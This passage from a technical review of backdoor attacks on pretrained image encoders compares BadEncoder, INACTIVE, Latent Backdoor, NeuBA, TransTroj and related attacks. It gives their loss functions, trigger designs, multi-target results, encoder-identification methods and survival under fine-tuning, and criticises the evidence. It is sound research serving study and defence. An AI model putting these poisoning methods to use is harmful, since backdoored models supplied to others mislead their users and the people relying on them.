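with α = 0.1 and β = 5 in most experiments. The first term keeps the marked picture close to the original. The second pushes its hue, saturation and brightness away from those of the altered copies in pretraining, which vary colour in their own ways. The third is BadEncoder's L0. Training alternates between the two networks: the injector takes a step on this loss, then the encoder takes a step on BadEncoder's three losses, using pictures from the current injector. The trigger and the encoder thus adapt to each other, which the square never does.

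| Encoder and head | GhostEncoder, success | GhostEncoder, accuracy change | INACTIVE, success | INACTIVE, accuracy change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10, STL10 | 96.57% | +0.14 | 99.68% | −2.12 |
| CIFAR10, GTSRB | 65.19% | −16.92 | 98.73% | −2.69 |
| CIFAR10, SVHN | 24.41% | −5.74 | 98.79% | +2.15 |
| STL10, CIFAR10 | 90.28% | −2.39 | 99.58% | +0.34 |
| STL10, GTSRB | 67.16% | −6.29 | 97.97% | −0.30 |
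| STL10, SVHN | 27.82% | −4.10 | 99.76% | +3.27 |

INACTIVE's average success rate is 99.09%. Its average accuracy is almost the same as the clean encoder's because the familiar gains on SVHN offset two losses of more than two points. Without the colour term, success with the STL10 encoder and a CIFAR10 head fell from 99.58% to 67.84%.

The attack also worked on Google's ImageNet encoder, with success rates from 96.00% to 100%, although accuracy on STL10 dropped from 95.68% to 93.48%. On CLIP, the researchers tested only a head trained for SVHN, and the attack's success rate was 99.95%. They report an average success rate of 99.62% for encoders from four other pretraining methods, but a traffic-sign head trained on one of these backdoored encoders had an accuracy of only 28.99%. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* gives no clean accuracies for these encoders, so it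 is unclear whether that one was poor to begin with or the attack ruined it.

### How invisible the trigger is

The paper uses several image-quality scores. The easiest to interpret is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for ordinary pictures with brightness levels from 0 to 255 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the marked and original pixels. INACTIVE averages 41.07 decibels in the six combinations, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels per pixel. The white square scores 14.20, or about 50 levels, all of it concentrated in one corner. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical pictures, is 0.98 for INACTIVE and 0.84 for the square.

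In some cases, the average makes the attack look better than it is. With the STL10 encoder, marked SVHN pictures score 25.65 decibels, a difference of about 13 levels per pixel, and on CLIP the score is 30.11, or about 8 levels. The injector's training loss includes these scores, so good values show that the optimisation worked but are weaker evidence about what people see.

A study with human viewers is a better test. For each attack, five people who had been briefed on backdoor triggers looked at 50 ImageNet pictures and their marked versions in random order, and judged whether each was clean. They were wrong 6.4% of the time about the white square and 49.5% of the time about INACTIVE, about the rate expected from guessing. Five viewers is a small sample, and the researchers concede that slight colour changes remain detectable. Viewers who could compare a marked picture with its original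 would presumably do better.

### What the frozen setting leaves open

These experiments test whether a user can avoid the supplier's backdoor by training a clean head on clean data. With a well-chosen reference image, the backdoor almost always survives. Using an encoder without retraining it is common, but it is also the easiest case for the attacker. BadEncoder's backdoor largely stops working under full fine-tuning.

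The main results also come from small encoders and are reported as single figures, with no estimate of how much they would vary if the experiments were repeated. Such an estimate is needed because two groups' results on SVHN differ by 74 points. Researchers still use the original design, and Huang and colleagues evaluated their 2026 detector partly on BadEncoder with 32 × 32 pictures and the 10 × 10 square. High success rates in this setting are weak evidence of what would happen with a much larger encoder such as DINOv3.

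The experiments also do not fully test how an attacker would deliver the trigger in practice. Jia and colleagues call the white square physically realisable, and someone could stick one on a road sign, but in their tests software pasted it into the same corner at the same size every time. INACTIVE requires more access, because the attacker must run the whole picture through the injector between the camera and the encoder. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that less visible triggers are often more fragile, and recommends that researchers report both how visible triggers are and how well they survive real image pipelines. The INACTIVE researchers partly did this. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% when they added simulated sensor noise, and ranged from 12% to 61% when they left out the colour term. They did not print a marked picture and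 photograph it again.

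## Experiments on what the attacker must know about the downstream task

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the user's task and picked a target class and a reference image to suit it. A real attacker would have to guess the task, and published attacks differ a good deal in how much the attacker must guess.

### Latent Backdoor: labelled pictures from a similar task

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents Latent Backdoor, an attack on users who download a trained classifier, freeze its early layers and retrain the last one or two. The attacker targets a class that the classifier lacks but a user may add later. In one scenario, the attacker releases a celebrity-recognition network and targets a politician who might become president. The backdoor takes effect only when the White House adds the new president's face to its own system.

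The attacker first replaces the classifier's final layer with one that includes the target class, and retrains the network on labelled pictures of that class and of similar ones. Next, the attacker fixes the trigger's shape and position and optimises its colours, so that marked pictures already resemble the target class at some internal layer K. The attacker then adjusts the weights to lower

$$J = \ell\big(y, F(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F^{K}(x\oplus e),\, \varphi\big)$$

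where F is the whole network, y the correct label of picture x, F^K the output of layer K, φ the average of that output over the target pictures, and D the mean squared difference. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second moves marked pictures towards the target class. Finally, the attacker puts the original last layer back, which removes the target class from the list of labels, and publishes the network with advice to freeze at least the first K layers.

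The second term serves much the same purpose as BadEncoder's L0. The first term makes the attack demanding because it requires a label for every image. BadEncoder's L2 keeps the encoder accurate by comparing it with the clean encoder, which requires no labels.

These labelled pictures need not come from the user's own dataset. In the traffic-sign test, the attacker used German signs and the user trained on American ones. In the face test, pictures of eight people other than the target gave a 100% success rate, and pictures of two gave 83.6%. But the task must be similar, so Yao and colleagues had to collect iris photographs to attack an iris scanner through a face-recognition network.

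The number of target pictures also matters:

| User's task | Target pictures | Success rate | Average success rate with one picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| American traffic signs | 50 | 100.0% | 70.1% |
| Faces | 45 | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Irises | 3 | 100.0% | 78.6% |

Here the target pictures came from the same source as the user's training data, which favors the attack. Yao and colleagues therefore also used their own phone photographs of street stop signs as targets. The success rate was again 100% with all the photographs and averaged 67.1% with only one.

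### BadEncoder and Latent Backdoor with one picture each

Jia and colleagues compared BadEncoder with Latent Backdoor, giving both attacks the same single reference image. They also gave Latent Backdoor 10% or 50% of the test pictures from the other classes in the user's dataset, with their labels, and measured success on the remaining pictures.

| Head trained on | Latent Backdoor, 10% of other pictures | Latent Backdoor, 50% | BadEncoder |
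| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTSRB | 7.14% | 12.63% | 98.73–98.81% |
| SVHN | 0.19% | 24.16% | 99.09–99.15% |
| STL10 | 9.63% | 12.77% | 99.39–99.59% |

Latent Backdoor's success rate of 12.77% on STL10 is lower than a good classifier would produce with no attack, because about 18% of the test pictures show trucks after half of the non-truck pictures are removed.

Jia and colleagues conclude that Latent Backdoor performs poorly on self-supervised encoders even when the attacker has plenty of labelled data. Their test does not fully support this, because the plentiful data covered only the non-target classes. The attacker had one picture of the target class, whereas Yao and colleagues used 45 or 50 in most of their tests. The single picture cannot explain the whole failure, however, because Latent Backdoor averaged 70.1% on traffic signs with one picture in its designers' own experiments. The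 network in those experiments had already learned to classify German signs, while Jia and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, which may have made the attack harder. The results do show that an attacker with one target picture should prefer BadEncoder, but they are weak evidence about an attacker with fifty.

### Food photographs as shadow data

Jia and colleagues also tested how much an attacker loses by not having the original training pictures. They used an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 and three shadow datasets of 10,000 pictures each. The first came from the pretraining set, the second held CIFAR10 pictures the encoder had never seen, and the third held photographs of food, which have little to do with either the pretraining pictures or the user's task.

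| Shadow dataset | Success on GTSRB | Success on SVHN | Success on STL10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining pictures | 98.19% | 98.30% | 99.55% |
| Unseen CIFAR10 pictures | 97.52% | 98.06% | 99.43% |
| Food photographs | 93.27% | 84.80% | 98.15% |

Losing access to the exact training pictures reduced the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Using food pictures instead lowered it by between 1.4 and 13.5 points, and accuracy on unmarked pictures stayed within 0.4 points of the clean encoder's on traffic signs and STL10. The weakest result, on house numbers, overstates the backdoor's effect because the baseline there was already 37.53%, but the backdoor still added about 47 points.

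Jia and colleagues do not explain why the attack weakened most on house numbers. The difference in appearance between food and digits can't be the whole reason, because the CIFAR10 pictures also look unlike digits and worked almost perfectly. The attacker's shadow pictures therefore need not resemble the user's pictures, though it helps if they resemble the ones the encoder was pretrained on.

### Choosing the reference image

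The choice of reference image matters far more. Jia and colleagues collected three photographs of trucks from the internet and ran the attack with each one, then with all three together.

| Reference image | Pictures with trigger labelled "truck" | Accuracy on unmarked pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck 0 | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| Truck 1 | 11.64% | 76.10% |
| Truck 2 | 0.23% | 75.63% |
| All three | 99.24% | 75.33% |

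The user's head labelled Truck 0 correctly and misclassified the other two, and marked pictures tend to share the reference's label, right or wrong.

The result for Truck 2 fits this explanation well. About a tenth of the test pictures are trucks, and a clean encoder gave a baseline of 10.38%. The backdoor lowered the rate to 0.23%, so it made the head mislabel even nearly all of the real trucks. The attacker controlled the marked pictures but sent them to the wrong class. Truck 1 is harder to interpret. If all the marked pictures had received the same wrong label, the rate should also have been near zero. It was 11.64%, so some of them probably fell on the "truck" side of a boundary. Jia and colleagues do not report which wrong labels the marked pictures received.

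They conclude from the last row that the attack works as long as the head classifies at least one reference correctly. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but the losses do not guarantee it. With several references, L0 rewards similarity to all of them at once. If their embeddings u₁, u₂ and u₃ have length 1 and stay where they are, then for a marked picture's embedding z, also of length 1,

$$s(z,u_1)+s(z,u_2)+s(z,u_3) = z\cdot(u_1+u_2+u_3)$$

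which is greatest when z points in the direction of the sum. Training therefore draws marked pictures to a compromise between the three references, and not to whichever one the head happens to label correctly.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a good reference lay at (0.90, 0.436) and a bad one at (0.436, 0.90). One good reference and two bad ones add up to (1.772, 2.236), which the head labels "other", so the attack fails. With ten classes, the attack may still succeed. If the head classifies one truck as a car and another as a ship, the two errors favor different classes, and "truck" can still have the highest score for the sum of the three references. Something like this may have happened in the experiment, which tested only one set of three pictures.

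An attacker could train a trial head on public pictures and discard any reference that it misclassifies. This would reduce the risk that the user's head misclassifies the reference, but would not remove it, because the user's head will have learned from different pictures.

### Output vectors fixed in advance

The attacker can also do without a target class. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proposed NeuBA, which replaces the reference image with an arbitrary vector. The attacker chooses a trigger and a vector v, then trains the network to output v whenever the trigger is present, alongside its ordinary pretraining. When a user later adds a classification head, v falls on one side of each of the head's decision boundaries, so all images with the trigger tend to get the same label.

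The attacker cannot predict which label that will be. In the experiments, the label changed with the random seed for the user's training, even when the network and the user's data were the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore plant six triggers, each a different 4 × 4 chessboard pattern, and pair them with six vectors that are far apart, hoping that at least one will produce whichever label the attacker wants.

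The researchers report a 100% success rate for both labels in all three of their image tasks, on two common network designs, with no loss of accuracy. These results have limited generality because every task had only two classes: organic or recyclable waste, cats or dogs, and two traffic signs picked from the 43 in GTSRB. The researchers also identified each trigger's label after the user's training and took the best success rate for each label across five seeds, whereas an attacker would face a single trained system and could not choose its seed.

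A simple calculation shows how quickly the odds worsen with more classes. If each of six triggers lands on one of k labels independently and with equal chances, the probability that at least one hits the label the attacker wants is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{6}$$

This is 98% for two labels, 47% for ten and 13% for the full set of 43 traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues expect individual triggers to work just as well when a task has many classes, but acknowledge that NeuBA is hard to apply when there are more classes than triggers.

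Independence is also an optimistic assumption. In a repeat of the test on a network with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals between layers, all six triggers produced "organic" in the waste task and "give way" in the traffic-sign task, so the attacker could not produce the other label. The same tendency appeared in ResNet, the family of networks used in BadEncoder's main experiments.

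In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) independently develop the same idea for language models and describe how the attacker can make up for the missing knowledge later. Once someone has built a spam filter on the altered model, the attacker sends it messages containing each trigger and notes which ones it labels "not spam". The attacker can learn the labels from the finished system this way if it accepts queries and one of the triggers happens to produce the right label.

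In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) plotted a ResNet18's embeddings of CIFAR10 pictures in two dimensions, together with NeuBA's preset vectors and some dog photographs from the web. The web photographs fell in the same region as CIFAR10's dogs, but none of the preset vectors did. An attacker can therefore use a single ordinary photograph to estimate where a class will lie.

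### What "task-agnostic" means

Researchers often call an attack task-agnostic if the attacker need not know the downstream task, but they disagree about which attacks qualify. Wang and colleagues, who propose the TransTroj attack, list BadEncoder as task-agnostic and as requiring no prior knowledge of the task. They call NeuBA only "partially" task-agnostic. In *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) write that BadEncoder does require knowledge of downstream tasks and training sets. They offer an untargeted watermark as an alternative.

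Much of the disagreement over what the attacker must know arises because "knowledge of the task" can mean knowing the user's dataset, knowing the list of classes, or knowing what a class means.

Wu and colleagues are mistaken about the dataset. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the user's data. They took their reference images from the internet, and the attack worked with food photographs as shadow data.

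The attacker does not need the full list of downstream classes but must guess at least one of them. TransTroj has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues call a backdoor task-agnostic if it works on any downstream task that includes the target class, and their attacker collects up to ten pictures of that class. BadEncoder is task-agnostic by this definition, but the definition assumes that the attacker has guessed a downstream class correctly, which is the guess Wu and colleagues have in mind.

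The attacker also has to know enough about what the class means to find a picture of it. A name is not enough if it is an internal code such as "defect type 7". The name may not be necessary, though, because the user's head gives marked pictures whatever label it gives the reference picture. If a user sorts vehicles into "commercial" and "private", a reference photograph of a lorry should send marked pictures to "commercial", even if the attacker never thought of that label. Strictly speaking, a BadEncoder attacker needs to predict how the user's head will label one particular picture. The two failed trucks show that an attacker can get this wrong even when they know the class list and what the class means. For systems that produce free text instead of labels, an attacker can choose a target image instead of a class.

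| Attack | What the attacker needs | Can the attacker choose the label in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent Backdoor | Labelled pictures from a similar task, including the target class | Yes |
| BadEncoder | Unlabelled pictures of any kind and one suitable picture of the target class | Yes |
| NeuBA | General pretraining data | No, only hope that one of several triggers hits it |

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) uses "task-agnostic" for a weaker goal. Its trigger makes any system built on the attacked language model give wrong answers, but does not steer it to a particular one. This requires no knowledge of the task but gives the attacker much less control. None of the attacks in the table lets an attacker who knows nothing about the task choose the resulting label.

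### Finding out which encoder a service uses

After release, the attacker may not know which products contain the encoder. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether an outsider can find out by sending images to a finished service and examining its outputs. The outsider has a list of candidate encoders and can obtain embeddings from each.

The method relies on pairs of pictures to which only one encoder gives similar embeddings. For each candidate encoder, the outsider takes ten ordinary photographs and makes five synthetic pictures for each, 50 in total. Each synthetic picture starts as random noise, and the outsider adjusts its pixels until the candidate gives it nearly the same embedding as the photograph. The outsider then sends the photographs and the synthetic pictures to the service. If the service uses that candidate, it should often give a synthetic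 picture the same label as its photograph. If it uses a different encoder, the synthetic picture is just noise, so the labels match only by chance.

Each candidate's score is its share of matches. To decide whether one score stands out, Fu and colleagues subtract the average of all the candidates' scores from each score and divide the result by their standard deviation. If exactly one candidate exceeds 1.7 on this scale, the outsider names it; otherwise, the outsider names none.

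Making the synthetic pictures takes about a million queries per candidate, because the outsider has to estimate from embeddings alone how each pixel change affects the result. At commercial encoder services' prices, this costs roughly $100. The service under investigation receives only a few hundred pictures.

Fu and colleagues built 18 image classifiers from six public encoders and three datasets, and their method correctly identified the encoder in 16. It identified no encoder in the other two, both trained on house numbers. From seven candidates, the method also identified the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about pictures.

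Some of these identifications rest on very few matching pictures. With six candidates, the scaled score is at most 5/√6, or 2.04, and it reaches that maximum whenever one candidate has any matches and the others have none. On Food-101, a dataset with 101 kinds of food, the method correctly identified CLIP with a scaled score of 2.04 from one matching picture out of 50. It identified two other encoders from two and three matches.

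The same weakness can produce false accusations. According to the paper's introduction, the method never names a wrong encoder, even if the right one is missing from the list. In the experiment on CIFAR10 classifiers, it named a wrong encoder in one case out of six. This happened because, in the published scores with the true encoder removed, one of the remaining five had a single match and the rest had none, which gave that encoder a scaled score of 1.79. Applying the rule to the Food-101 scores in the same way produces another error, for the classifier built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50. An outsider could probably avoid most such mistakes by making more synthetic pictures and requiring a minimum number of matches.

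All the encoders in these tests were clean, and the method identifies an encoder without revealing whether it has a backdoor. A supplier who planted a backdoor can find the systems that contain it more easily by sending each service a few pictures with and without the trigger and checking whether the labels change. The inference method would be more useful to someone without a trigger, such as a customer who wants to know whether a service relies on a distrusted supplier. It is unknown whether the method could tell a backdoored copy from the clean original. BadEncoder's losses keep the two encoders' embeddings of ordinary pictures almost identical, but they include no similar constraint for synthetic noise.

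## Experiments with several tasks and classes targeted at once

An attacker who has to guess what users will build can improve the odds by planting several backdoors in one encoder. BadEncoder needs little change for this. The attacker lists t pairs of a downstream task and a target class, such as traffic signs with "priority sign" and house numbers with "one". Each pair i gets its own trigger e_i and its own set R_i of reference images. The loss that creates the backdoors then sums over the pairs:

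$$L_0 = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{r\in R_i}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus e_i),\, f'(r)\big)}{|D|\,\sum_{i=1}^{t}|R_i|}$$

L1 is also averaged over all the references, and L2 stays the same. With one reference per pair, L0 is the unweighted average of t single-target losses. Otherwise, pairs with more references get more weight. If an attacker has ten photographs of stop signs and one of a truck, the stop signs get ten elevenths of the weight in L0.

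The different triggers' embeddings separate only because the clean encoder already gives the reference images different embeddings, which L1 preserves. No term in the loss pushes the triggers' embeddings apart.

### One user's system and another task's trigger

Jia and colleagues planted three backdoors in an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10. The triggers were a white square in the bottom right corner for "priority sign", a green square in the upper left for the digit "one", and a purple square in the centre for "truck".

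Suppose someone builds a traffic-sign classifier on this encoder, and it receives an image of a stop sign with the green square. The encoder gives the image nearly the same embedding as the reference photograph of a digit. The head has no label for digits, so it outputs whichever of its 43 sign labels scores highest for that embedding. A yield sign with a green square gets almost the same embedding, so it most likely gets the same wrong label.

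| Trigger | Traffic-sign system | House-number system | Animal and vehicle system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White square | "priority sign" | an arbitrary digit | an arbitrary class |
| Green square | an arbitrary sign | "one" | an arbitrary class |
| Purple square | an arbitrary sign | an arbitrary digit | "truck" |

Jia and colleagues measured only the three combinations with a chosen label. The other six are predictions based on how the attack works, and actual results may be less consistent. For example, a head trained on traffic signs has not been trained on house numbers, so the house-number reference could lie close to a boundary between two signs, and marked pictures would then be split between them. Either way, all three triggers probably disrupt all three systems, but each gives the attacker the intended label in only one. The attacker could discover the accidental labels by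 querying the finished system, as with NeuBA.

### BadEncoder with three targets

| Task | Success, one backdoor | Success, three backdoors | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, three backdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTSRB | 98.64% | 93.35% | 81.84% | 82.98% |
| SVHN | 99.14% | 100.00% | 58.50% | 69.74% |
| STL10 | 99.73% | 100.00% | 76.14% | 75.75% |

Accuracy on unmarked pictures stayed about the same, except for the usual unexplained gain on house numbers. The attack became clearly less effective only on traffic signs, where the share of marked pictures not classified as the target label rose from 1.36% to 6.65%.

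One possible cause of the drop is that, with three pairs, each backdoor accounts for only a third of L0, while L2 keeps its full weight. For any single backdoor, this resembles tripling λ2, and in the single-target tests the attack weakened once λ2 exceeded about 1. But those tests used STL10, where using three backdoors did not weaken the attack, so this dilution cannot be the whole explanation. The drop may also be partly chance, since it comes from one run, and changing only the head's learning rate lowered success by about as much in an earlier test. Jia and colleagues do not report which labels the failed pictures received, so it is unclear whether the triggers were confused with one another or the white square had too little effect.

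In another test, the three targets were classes of the same task, STL10, so a single head had to give the same test pictures three different labels depending on which square was added. The success rates were 99.73% for "airplane", 99.86% for "horse" and 100% for "truck", and accuracy was 75.61%, compared with 76.14% for the clean encoder. However, the squares differed in both colour and position, which makes them about as easy to tell apart as triggers can be.

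### TransTroj with five targets

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test of their attack, TransTroj, which first optimises each trigger to resemble its target class. They planted five backdoors in one ResNet-18, then fully fine-tuned a copy for each of five tasks. Each trigger is a faint pattern covering the whole image, so the triggers all occupy the same pixels, unlike the squares Jia and colleagues used.

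| Task | Target class | Success, one backdoor | Success, five backdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | Leopard | 100.00% | 99.89% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Yield sign | not comparable | 99.98% |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | Sunflower | 98.68% | 98.21% |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | Dog | not comparable | 99.27% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | Samoyed | 99.73% | 99.51% |

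The paper's text reports success above 99% throughout, but its table gives 98.21% for the sunflower. Changes in accuracy on unmarked pictures ranged from −0.99 to +0.26 percentage points.

For three of the targets, Wang and colleagues also report results for an encoder with only that backdoor. Adding the other four backdoors lowers these results by at most 0.47 points, or about eight pictures in the Caltech 101 test set, which is too few to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. At this scale, the backdoors hardly interfere with one another.

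### One trigger for a class that several tasks share

The five-target test used a separate trigger for each task, but one trigger can be enough if the tasks have a class in common. Wang and colleagues chose three classes that occur in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256, and planted a backdoor for each one in a separate copy of the encoder.

| Target class | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
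| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunflower | 100.00% | 98.68% | 98.79% |
| Leopard | 100.00% | 97.24% | 99.04% |
| Kangaroo | 99.99% | 98.21% | 97.39% |

The attacker only has to guess that some user will want to recognise sunflowers. In a similar test on CLIP, the success rate was 100% on all three datasets for both zero-shot use and trained heads, and at least 98.85% after fine-tuning. The three datasets aren't fully independent evidence, because Caltech 256 is an extension of Caltech 101.

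An attacker can achieve the same effect by poisoning the pretraining data. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) describes an attack that needs a target class and a few reference images. It tests one poisoned encoder on three tasks drawn at random from ImageNet classes that include the target, and reports success rates of 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1%. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) aims to extend the idea to vision tasks other than classification, using triggers that carry the texture of the target class.

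A shared meaning is not always enough for a backdoor to carry over. When Wang and colleagues replaced their optimised sunflower trigger with a pattern of regular stripes, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was 90.61% on Caltech 101 but only 1.43% on CIFAR-100. Jin and colleagues found a similar limit with digits. Their backdoor had a flip rate of 45.22% on a system fine-tuned and tested on house numbers. The rate fell to 1.07% when they tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that mean the same as those in house numbers but look very different, and to 0.04% when the user also fine-tuned on MNIST.

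### One trigger that disrupts every task

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) pursues the weaker goal of *BadPre* in audio, which is to make every system fail when the trigger is present. The attacker picks a trigger and a vector, then alters a general-purpose sound model without using any information about the downstream tasks. The trigger sharply lowered performance on every task in a standard set of speech benchmarks. On some tasks, such as speech recognition, performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The attacker could not choose what the systems would output instead.

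*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) alters the input images, not the encoder's weights. It counts a changed prediction as a success only if the new label is the one the attacker intended.

Targeted and disruptive attacks need different measures of success, and both need a baseline. Jin and colleagues treat NeuBA as a disruptive attack and measure its success by the error rate on images with the trigger. After full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 on the tumour task, this rate was 15.66%. The same model's accuracy on images without the trigger was 84.39%, an error rate of 15.61%, so the trigger had practically no effect.

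| Design | What the attacker must guess | Result when the guess is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate trigger for each task and class | Each task's target class | The chosen label in each task |
| One trigger for a shared class | One class that many users will include | The same class in every task that has it |
| One trigger for disruption | Nothing about the tasks | Wrong output, not of the attacker's choosing |

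The first two designs can overlap. In the five-target encoder, the Samoyed trigger would probably also produce "dog" on Caltech 256, because a Samoyed is a dog. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Interference between triggers

Experiments on other systems suggest that triggers can interfere badly with one another if the attacker does not keep them apart. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models tuned on data that an attacker had poisoned so that each trigger makes the model mention a different target when it describes a picture. The attacker leaves the image encoder unchanged. They measured the success rate and the confusion rate, which is the share of pictures containing a trigger for which the model mentioned another trigger's target.

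With faint wave patterns as triggers, the attack's success rate on the model LLaVA-1.5 fell from 93.00% with one target to 51.10% with two and 27.93% with four. With four targets, the model produced the wrong target in another 69.43% of cases (the confusion rate). It therefore produced one of the attacker's targets about 97% of the time, but the correct one only slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance. An older method that blends a fixed pattern into the image had a 92.35% success rate with four targets.

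MTAttack avoids most of the confusion by optimising the triggers together. For N triggers, it minimises the average over clean pictures of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log\big(e^{c_{i0}}+e^{c_{i1}}+\dots+e^{c_{iN}}\big)-c_{ii}\Big)$$

where c_ik is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a picture with trigger i and the learned centre of group k. Group 0 holds the unmarked pictures, and every other group holds the pictures with one particular trigger. Like SimCLR's loss, this one rewards similarity to the right partner relative to all the others. A second term pulls each group tightly around its centre. With four targets, success was 98.13% and confusion 1.85%.

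BadEncoder's attacker has the advantage of being able to train the encoder until it separates the triggers. This would presumably be harder if the triggers looked similar or the target classes were closely related. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses visual concepts already present in an image as triggers, instead of added patterns. It found a modest drop in success with two concepts at once, and suggests that the concepts conflict because they are correlated.

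Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, poisoned ordinary image classifiers with ten kinds of trigger. When they planted all ten together, the average success rate was 98.50% with a common target and 86.40% with random targets. When they planted the triggers one after another, later ones tended to erase earlier ones. A single-pixel trigger worked 91.85% of the time at first, 40.95% after the second trigger was planted and 2.48% after the third.

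The same could happen to an encoder that passes through two malicious suppliers. The second supplier's L2 would preserve the embeddings of ordinary pictures, but no term would preserve the embeddings of pictures with the first supplier's trigger. None of the encoder experiments described here tests this.

### Dozens of targets

The largest number of backdoors in any of these image encoders is five. Attacks on other models have had many more targets. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), the average success rate declined gradually as the number of target speakers grew to 50, but the system mistook one target for another at most 0.35% of the time. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) targeted all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a classifier at once, with success rates of up to 91.3%. They poisoned as little as 0.16% of the training images, or about two per class.

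Such a small number of pictures can be enough because the backdoors reinforce one another. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that if an attacker designs triggers around features that similar classes share, learning the trigger for one class also strengthens the triggers for others. BadEncoder lacks this reinforcement because its triggers are unrelated patterns that the encoder must learn separately. With fifty targets, each backdoor would account for only a fiftieth of L0. The attacker could compensate by giving L0 more weight, though this might reduce accuracy.

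*PoisonedEncoder*, which poisons the pretraining data, reports that attacking three tasks at once worked about as well as attacking each separately, provided each task had the same amount of poison as in the separate attacks. Success rates fell when the three tasks shared a fixed total of 1% of the pretraining data.

### Effects on detection

Extra backdoors could make an encoder easier or harder to detect. Feng and colleagues' detector searches for a small pattern that gives unrelated pictures nearly the same embedding. An encoder with five backdoors has at least five such patterns, and finding any one of them would be enough to flag the encoder.

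For classifiers, by contrast, the evidence suggests that attacks with several target classes are harder to detect. Many detectors look for a single class that is unusually easy to reach, and no class stands out if the attacker makes them all easy to reach. Li and colleagues found that four detection methods had some success when their ten triggers shared a target but struggled when the targets varied, and none could identify the targets correctly. This weakness may not affect Feng and colleagues' method, which does not compare classes.

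Jia and colleagues tested defences only on encoders with a single target, so their results don't show how well those defences work against encoders with several. Finding and disabling one trigger might falsely reassure a user, who would not know how many others remain.

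## Experiments in which the user retrains the encoder

Whether a backdoor survives full fine-tuning depends on the attack and on how much training changes the weights. BadEncoder's backdoor usually disappears. Researchers have since designed backdoors that survive fine-tuning, including some that do nothing until the user has fine-tuned the encoder.

### Why fine-tuning can erase a backdoor

The user's training images contain no trigger. The attacker's training corrected the encoder's response to the trigger at every step, but the user's training measures only how well the network classifies clean images, so that response can drift without raising the training loss. When a network loses earlier learning this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

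A short calculation shows why the drift tends to harm the attacker. Let L_u be the user's loss and L_b a loss that is low when pictures with the trigger get the target label. Their gradients at the current weights θ are g_u and g_b. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η moves the weights to θ − ηg_u, and to second order

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_u)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_u\cdot g_b+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_u^{\top}H\,g_u$$

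where H describes the curvature of L_b. If the attacker trained the backdoor thoroughly and the user's head already works, L_b starts near a minimum. There g_b is almost zero and the curvature term cannot be negative, so the first steps either leave the backdoor alone or weaken it. After that, the middle term could repair the backdoor, but only if g_u and g_b happened to point in similar directions. BadEncoder has no loss term that encourages this.

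The distance the weights travel matters too. Jin and colleagues derive a limit on it for plain gradient descent. If the gradient of the user's loss changes by at most M per unit of movement, then after T steps

$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert\le\frac{\gamma}{M}\Big((1+\eta M)^T-1\Big)$$

where γ is the length of the gradient at the start. For short, gentle training the right-hand side is roughly ηTγ. The weights therefore stay close to the attacker's if the learning rate is low, if there are few steps, or if the network already suits the user's data.

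### BadEncoder after one epoch

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) used BadEncoder's published code to backdoor a ResNet18 pretrained on CIFAR10, then built STL10 classifiers on it. The attack's success rate was 99.8% with the encoder frozen, but fell to 12.7% after one epoch (a single pass through the training images) of full fine-tuning. The baseline for this task is about 10%, so the backdoor had almost vanished.

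Forgetting can't explain another of their results, because the encoder was frozen. With an STL10 encoder and a CIFAR10 head, the success rate was only 0.2%, whereas Jia and colleagues had reported 98.51% for the same combination. A rate far below 10% suggests that the trigger was still shifting images to another class, but the wrong one, as with one of the failed truck photographs.

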